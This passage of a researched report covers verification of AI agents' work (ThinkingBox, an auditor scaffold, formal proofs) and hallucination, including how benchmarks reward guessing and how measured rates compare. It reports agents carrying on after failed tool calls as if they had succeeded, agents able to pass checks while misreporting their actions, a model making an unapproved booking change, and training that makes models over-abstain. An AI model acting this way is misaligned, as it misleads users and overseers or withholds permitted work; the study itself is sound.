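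Li and colleagues then asked how many failures a simpler check would have missed. They examined the 79,853 failures among 121,680 runs by 12 of the models, looking for outward signs of completion.

| Signs of completion in the failed runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A closing message that asks no question | 84.9% |
| The same, and at least one tool call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, and no explicit error in the last tool response | 67.2% |

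A supervisor who relied on all three signs would have accepted two thirds of the failed runs. Even if every successful run also showed these signs, 56% of the runs that looked complete would have been failures. In 77.6% of the failed runs, a field held the wrong value. In 43.3%, the agent had made a change it should not have made, and in 25.4%, it had not made a required change.

Newer models still had this problem. In 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's, a tool had returned an error, refused an action or found nothing, and the agent did not recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues counted these failures even if the agent had made other mistakes, so the failed call was not always the cause. But in nearly all of the failed runs, the agent had received some sign of trouble.

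The repeated runs also show which models a good check would help most. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's failures that came from tasks it never solved, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times | Failures from tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 62% |
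| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and the open model Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate. But if software could detect every failed run, restore the records and start again, up to 20 times, Kimi-K3 would complete 94% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra only 71%, because most of GPT-6 Astra's failures would recur.

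However, no company has such a check for live work, because ThinkingBox compares the records with an answer that its designers prepared in advance, like the answer key in the early self-correction experiments. An agent at work can read a record back after changing it, which would have exposed the empty field in the quiet-room booking. Reading back does not help if the agent chose the wrong change. In another task, described in Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a customer asks to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and reading the record back would not have exposed the error, because the record matched the change the agent had set out to make.

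Each task has only one correct final state, so the test leaves out requests that a competent employee could settle in several ways. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the check doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can pass while giving a false account of what it did.

### A separate auditor

A second model can check an agent's work without being given the correct answer. Tsui suggests that passing one model's output to another might avoid the blind spot, since the second model would be checking an error it did not make. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold they built at Alibaba that works this way, although they designed it mainly to keep track of long tasks.

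The scaffold splits the work among three roles. A manager chooses the next subtask and writes the criteria for completing it. An executor carries it out in a fresh context. An auditor checks the files, screens or test results against the manager's criteria. The auditor can't change anything, and it sees the executor's report but not the steps that led to it. The manager marks a subtask as complete only when the auditor has found evidence that it is. All three roles normally use the same model, so any gain comes from the arrangement rather than a stronger reviewer.

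The table gives the share of tasks completed with and without the scaffold.

| Test | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command-line work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

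The WeaveBench comparison is the most informative because both conditions used the same model and the same coding agent, Claude Code. On OSWorld 2.0, the scaffold could also use the command line, while the baseline agent worked only through the screen.

In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to correct a document's heading styles using the word processor's menus. Without the scaffold, Qwen edited the file directly, saw that the headings looked right, stopped and scored zero. With the scaffold, it used the menus, and the auditor read the file to confirm that all 15 headings had the right style. In another task, Qwen without the scaffold recognised that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. The scaffold instead recorded the failed attempt, and later executors collected the missing evidence.

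These gains reflect the whole scaffold, which also divides the task and clears the context between subtasks. Both changes can reduce errors without any audit. With the scaffold, Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench as it did alone, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. The auditor accounted for 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the test.

The scaffold helped less on short analytical problems, and sometimes made results worse. Ma and colleagues explain that an audit can detect a wrong result and prompt another attempt, but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

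### Machine-checked proofs

The most dependable checks exist for mathematical proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's invented steps do little damage here, because the program rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

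Such a checker does not alter correct proofs, so s is zero, and it accepts almost no wrong ones. The model's error rate then affects the number of attempts needed far more than the reliability of the result. A model that proves a given statement in one attempt out of five needs five attempts on average. A vote among the same attempts could easily pick a wrong answer, but with a proof checker one correct proof is enough.

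In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test can reveal a crash but can't show that none is possible. The researchers therefore turned the tests into formal statements that no permitted input makes the program crash, and Claude had to prove these statements for the compiled machine code.

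The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a typical program, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). If one line in 10,000 were wrong, a typical program's proof would contain about 60 errors, and any one of them could make it worthless. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described a proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. With 99.9% accuracy on each theorem and no checker, the chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a trillion.

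A failed proof can also be informative, because the statement may be false. OpenNET reports that, while working on the libraries, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

A proof guarantees only the properties that were formally stated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A library covered by these proofs could still return wrong results. Errors can also occur in software outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, describes fuzz-testing a compression program that had been proved correct and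 finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run.

Somebody must also decide what to prove. Kleppmann expects AI agents to help translate people's wishes into formal statements. He acknowledges that the translation could lose subtleties, but considers this risk manageable.

### Which failures each remedy can remove

A better prompt is enough when the model lacked an instruction or didn't use an ability it already had. The word "Wait" addresses the second problem. Huang and colleagues found a clear case of a missing instruction in an earlier study of self-correction, which asked models to write text that met certain requirements. The study's review prompt explained the requirements more fully than its original question did, and the score rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after review. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the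 first answers scored 81.8%, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%.

Training is needed when a model can do a task but doesn't do it dependably. It can use checks that are unavailable in live work, because the developers know the answers to their practice tasks. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark, rewarding it only when the final records were right. Its average success on the 507 benchmark tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number it solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The trained model left the suite booking alone in all 20 attempts. But the number of tasks solved at least once fell from 453 to 446, so the training made existing successes more repeatable without adding new ones. Since the practice tasks ran in the same test environment, the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

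Neither remedy lets an agent find out what a database contains at a given moment. Correcting a false belief about the outside world requires a tool that can check it, and a scaffold that makes the agent use the tool before taking a step that depends on the answer. Calculations, file operations and program tests should also be checked by tools, because ordinary software can do this with little effort and almost never turns a correct result into a wrong one.

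Some work can't be checked easily, such as deciding what a customer wants, interpreting an ambiguous policy or judging whether an argument is sound. A person or another language model then has to review it, and a model may well make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer fixes half of those errors, the review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer changes fewer than one in 198 correct judgments to wrong ones.

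## Tests that reward guessing as a cause of hallucination

Outside checks catch errors after a model makes them, but a model could also avoid many errors by abstaining, or declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models seldom abstain because most tests give no credit for it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument and adds experiments. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI.

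### Why basic training produces false statements

During its basic training, or pretraining, a model learns to assign probabilities to text so that they match what people write. A model that always output "I don't know", or only repeated sentences from error-free training text, would never state a falsehood. But pretraining discourages both behaviors because they match the full range of human writing badly.

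Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with a good match must make certain kinds of error, even if its training text contains none. They compare writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is

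err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test statements the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of real text above the probability threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

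The proof deals with two ways to misjudge a statement. First, a model can give a falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there, which explains the factor of 2. Second, a model can give valid statements a probability of 1/|E| or less. If such statements make up 10% of real text, about 10% of a calibrated model's output must also consist of statements with probabilities that low. There are only |V| valid statements, so the valid ones in this group can make up at most |V|/|E| of all output. The rest of the group must be false.

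A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges the validity of 10% of birthday statements and its calibration error δ is 1%, at least about 18.5% of its answers are false.

Pretraining keeps δ small, because if a model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its training score. Later training can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

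### Facts that appear only once

The bound applies to any kind of error, so how often a model errs depends on how hard it is to tell valid outputs from invalid ones. Spelling follows patterns that models learn well. Counting letters is harder for a model that receives words as tokens. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoids this error by spelling the word out and counting the letters. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date that was missing from its training text, however much it reasons.

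For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, a film star's three times, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Statisticians use this share to estimate how much a sample has missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Here, it implies that roughly 20% of future questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model will give dates for these people about as often as dates are given in its training text, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

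With N training examples, the exact bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. If 20% of birthdays are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum is 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million. The familiar figure of "at least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

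Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the theory because training text mentions capitals constantly. References to books and articles fit less well, because models have been notorious for inventing references even though most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. The singleton rate therefore explains one important source of hallucination, but not all of them.

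### Why guessing pays on most tests

The statistical argument applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Further training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some remains because developers choose models and training methods by their test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guessed would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would still score higher than a model that always answered "I don't know".

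The researchers examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards to see how common such grading is. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that gives no real help may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair one with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

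A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows that this grading can hide differences between models. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's figures from 2025. The other rows come from the 2026 paper, which calls the newer model GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
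| GPT-5-mini, new run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, new run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's figures, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini but gave nearly as many wrong answers as it did. GPT-5-mini's low error rate had therefore come almost entirely from abstaining, not from knowing more. By abstaining, it gave up 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and avoided 55.9 points of wrong ones, or nearly ten errors for each correct answer lost.

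The same comparison counts somewhat against the claim that tests cause hallucination to persist. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half of these questions, although this lowered its accuracy score. Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong may discourage abstention, but evidently a developer can still train a model to abstain.

### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Some school examinations discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule with an adjustable threshold, t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

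p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence.

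| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No single penalty suits every question, since a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend an "open rubric", in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. They want developers of the main benchmarks to adopt such rubrics, because separate tests for hallucination attract little attention.

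The 2026 paper reports a test of this on SimpleQA with four leading models. It also tests a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the effect when the question included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with consistency check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with consistency check |
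|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. The comparison with no penalty is less informative, because the researchers changed the method for it and had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

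Stating the penalty also helped without the check when the penalty was 1, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so telling a model the rules does not ensure that it can judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

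### Training models to abstain

The 2026 experiment shows which methods a test would favour, but since nobody retrained the models, it doesn't show whether different tests would lead developers to build models that hallucinate less. Experiments that change the reward during training test one part of the causal claim more directly.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a separate reward for saying "I don't know". Across several models and sets of questions, adjusting this reward controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination. This supports the idea that models guess partly because training rewards guessing. It also confirms that a cautious model declines some questions it would have answered correctly.

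A badly chosen reward can make a model stop answering altogether. *KARL* (2026) reports experiments that trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with fixed rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose three attempts are wrong and score −1, while one abstains and scores 0. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces abstention. Once every attempt at a question is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if further attempts would sometimes have found the answer.

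*KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and finds that it blocks gains in accuracy and can reduce it. It proposes a reward that accounts for what the model knows. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar collapse, in which the model also loses the pull back towards its starting version that normally stabilises training.

These results are evidence that a penalty for errors is not enough by itself. The penalty determines how confident a model must be for answering to score better than abstaining, but the training must still teach it which questions it can answer. The experiments also do not show how strongly public leaderboards influence what developers reward, which is the other part of Kalai and colleagues' causal claim. Their survey establishes that the incentive exists but does not measure the size of its effect.

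Grading for real use is harder still because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and a long answer may mix true claims, false ones and guesses. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

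Several papers present hallucination as a mathematical necessity. Their theorems depend on how they define hallucination and what they allow a model to do.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They assumed error-free training text with at most one arbitrary fact in each document, and a model that generates text without a prompt. The model must be calibrated, meaning roughly that it generates each piece of information about as often as that information occurs in real text. They also assumed that facts missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about how probable the various facts are, the bound gives no information once the training set is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

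Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Training after pretraining can reduce it by making the model less calibrated in their sense, for example so that it produces fewer unsupported facts than its training text would suggest.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion without assuming calibration. They define a language model as any computer program that turns an input into an output, and assume that every input has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if it gives a different output for even one input. Their proof lists all the models in a set and all possible inputs, then defines the correct outputs so that each model is wrong on at least one input. If the first model outputs "blue" for the first input, the correct output is something else. The correct output for the second input differs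 from the second model's output, and so on. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function constructed to differ from the models' outputs, so it doesn't show that they must be wrong about birthdays or the contents of a file. The theorem also allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it differs from that output. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for treating "I don't know" in the same way.

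Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that errors on infinitely many inputs can still be extremely rare. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that failed on every question longer than 20 words would fail on infinitely many possible questions, but only about one in a million of the questions users asked would be that long. The paper proves that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes. The proof requires some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. It doesn't show that current training methods achieve such low rates.

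Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue from computing time and apply the argument to agents. They assume a model performs about N² · d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. A small Llama model they measured performed the same 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, however hard the question. They conclude that a model must hallucinate on any task that needs more operations than the model performs. They count an answer that happens to be right as a hallucination too, because the model can't have carried out the task properly.

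They extend this to agents that check one another's work. They calculate that an agent would have to compare a route through 20 cities with about 10^17 others to verify that it is the shortest.

A fixed amount of computation limits what a model can work out in one go, but a model that writes out its working performs more computation with every token. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps enough, since the computation per token is still limited and models can write only so many tokens. In the running-sum experiment, however, written working helped a great deal. Agents can also run ordinary programs. A standard algorithm finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, so the figure of 10^17 applies only if the checker uses brute force. Sikka and Sikka accept that systems combining models with other tools or other models can do more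 than one model alone.

Their theorem also leaves out abstention. A model can decline to answer a problem it can't solve. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers what it has stored or can calculate, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so a system can answer questions without hallucinating. But the program is far less useful than a language model, and the example doesn't show how many good answers a capable model would have to withhold to avoid errors.

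### What abstention can do for an agent

A user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but an agent in the middle of a task still needs the missing fact. Abstaining keeps the agent from stating something false, but how much it helps depends on what the agent does next, such as searching, rereading a file or asking the user.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, then learns to stop and ask for help at half of the steps it would have got wrong. Its chance of completing a 100-step task without help is still 37%, but in about 32% of runs it now asks for help before it has made any mistake. If it gets the right answer every time it asks, its success rate rises to 61%.

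Unnecessary stops compound over a task just as errors do. If the agent also stops at 1% of the steps it would have got right, only 13% of runs finish correctly without a request for help. Its supervisor would have to answer about one and a half questions per task, most of them unnecessary. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes bank transfers but not for one that renames photographs.

The threshold rule can account for such differences. If a wrong deletion does 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should delete only when it is more than 99.9% sure. It can run a search on a guess if repeating the search does no harm.

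All this requires the agent's confidence to drop when it is about to make a mistake. Repeated runs of the same tasks can test this calibration. Gemini CLI registered no doubt about the folder it had failed to create, so a rule about uncertain steps would not have saved Gupta's files. Rare slips in long calculations are equally hard to catch this way. Such a rule is more promising when a tool's response warns the agent, as in nearly all the failed ThinkingBox runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the agent could then stop and ask.

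Most tests of agents give no credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, for example, gives a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty the same score, and Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence thresholds to it. Suppose one agent submits repairs for 100 bugs and gets 60 right, while another submits only 50 and gets 45 right. Under the present grading, the first agent scores 60 and the second 45. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, each error would lose 3 points, so the first agent would score −60 and the second 30.

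## Measured hallucination rates from o1 to the models of late 2026

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from under 1% to 94%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the tests count, which can give the same set of answers very different rates.

### Three ways to count the same errors

Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Model B gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and declines 60. A tester can divide the wrong answers by any of three totals.

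| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Attempted questions | 30/90 = 33% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 30/40 = 75% | 20/80 = 25% |

False answers as a share of all questions show how many a user will receive. As a share of attempted questions, they show how far to trust an answer the model gives. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often the model guesses when it doesn't know.

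By that last measure, Model A's rate is three times as high as Model B's, although Model A gets three times as many questions right and is more reliable when it does answer. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Model A correctly answered the ten questions it had declined, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, and its rate would rise from 75% to 100% with no new errors.

Long answers contain many claims, so a tester must also choose whether to count wrong claims or responses with at least one error. The company Vectara, for example, has models summarise a supplied text and counts the summaries that contain a hallucination. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives Vectara's 2025 rates as 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Grok 4. If each summary makes ten claims and errors are independent, a rate of 4.8% per summary means that about 0.5%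 of claims are wrong.

In a summarization test, the prompt contains everything the model needs, so an error means it departed from the text. A question without tools tests what the model learned in training. With a search engine, the result depends on whether the model looks the fact up and reads the page correctly. Because these three settings test different things, their rates shouldn't be combined in one series.

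### Why o3 hallucinated more than o1

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its safety tests and known problems. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that both reasoning models hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1, on SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA is a set of questions about people, based on public facts.

The table gives the published shares of correct and wrong answers. The other columns can be calculated from these if both are shares of all questions, as they are in OpenAI's later SimpleQA figures.

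| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

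On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1 and also more correct ones. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, and the figures are consistent with that. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 matched o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it was right on about 41% of the extra ones, compared with o1's 75% on those it attempted. A lower rate on the extra questions would be expected if o1 had been declining the harder ones.

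The reversal therefore looks like a greater willingness to answer rather than a loss of knowledge. Whether it made the model worse depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31 on PersonQA and o3 scores 26. The two models tie if a wrong answer loses about 0.7 points instead.

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It did not explain why o3 had become more likely to answer, and called for more research. Training that rewards guessing is a plausible cause, but the system card reports no test of it.

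### GPT-5 with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. In its tests, OpenAI calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, which also has mini and nano versions. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists these models' SimpleQA results without search. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

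| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 54% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 54% in this system card and 49% in April's, so a gap of a few points between two system cards is weak evidence of a difference between models. On this test, gpt-5-thinking answered only slightly more questions correctly than o3. On about nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Only the mini and nano versions abstained often.

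The improvement was much larger on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. Responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so shorter answers can't explain the gain. These figures imply that o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3.

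Search accounts for part of the difference between these results and those on SimpleQA. OpenAI also ran FActScore with and without browsing. FActScore checks the individual claims in biographies that a model writes. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong, combining OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Without search | With search |
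|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Search removed between 73% and 86% of each model's errors. Even without search, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was less than a sixth of o3's, although the two answered almost the same number of SimpleQA questions correctly. The mini version did as well as the full model despite answering less than half as many of those questions correctly. A model can leave uncertain details out of a biography, unlike a SimpleQA answer, which requires one particular fact. The newer models seem to have become better at choosing what to leave out.

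The models did much worse when a task required exact details from memory. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong in a test of literature reviews, according to an account republished by Human Progress. That was half GPT-4o's rate.

### System cards from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later tested three generations of models together on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that the share of wrong claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with a major error also rose, from 7.3% to 8.8%, and then fell to 5.8%.

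These figures can't be added to the earlier series, because the prompts or the grading must have changed between the tests. OpenAI first reported that 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning model were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. In the later test, one of these rates is a quarter of what it was and the other is 50% higher.

More recent cards mostly report improvement over the previous model. According to OpenAI figures in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

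OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. OpenAI warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

Testing on flagged conversations can also favour a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 10% of conversations, and their errors are unrelated. On conversations chosen because the old model failed, the new model will fail about 10% of the time, while the old one will fail more often if its errors tend to repeat. The new model will look better even though the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI collected the examples from users of its "prior models", so this bias would affect the comparison to the extent that the examples came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

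Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. They mentioned the internal hallucination benchmark in particular.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If the rest of its answers were wrong, it answered 27% of the questions incorrectly, or about two thirds of those it didn't get right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

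Five months later, the o3 pattern recurred. When answering questions without tools, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, according to Anthropic.

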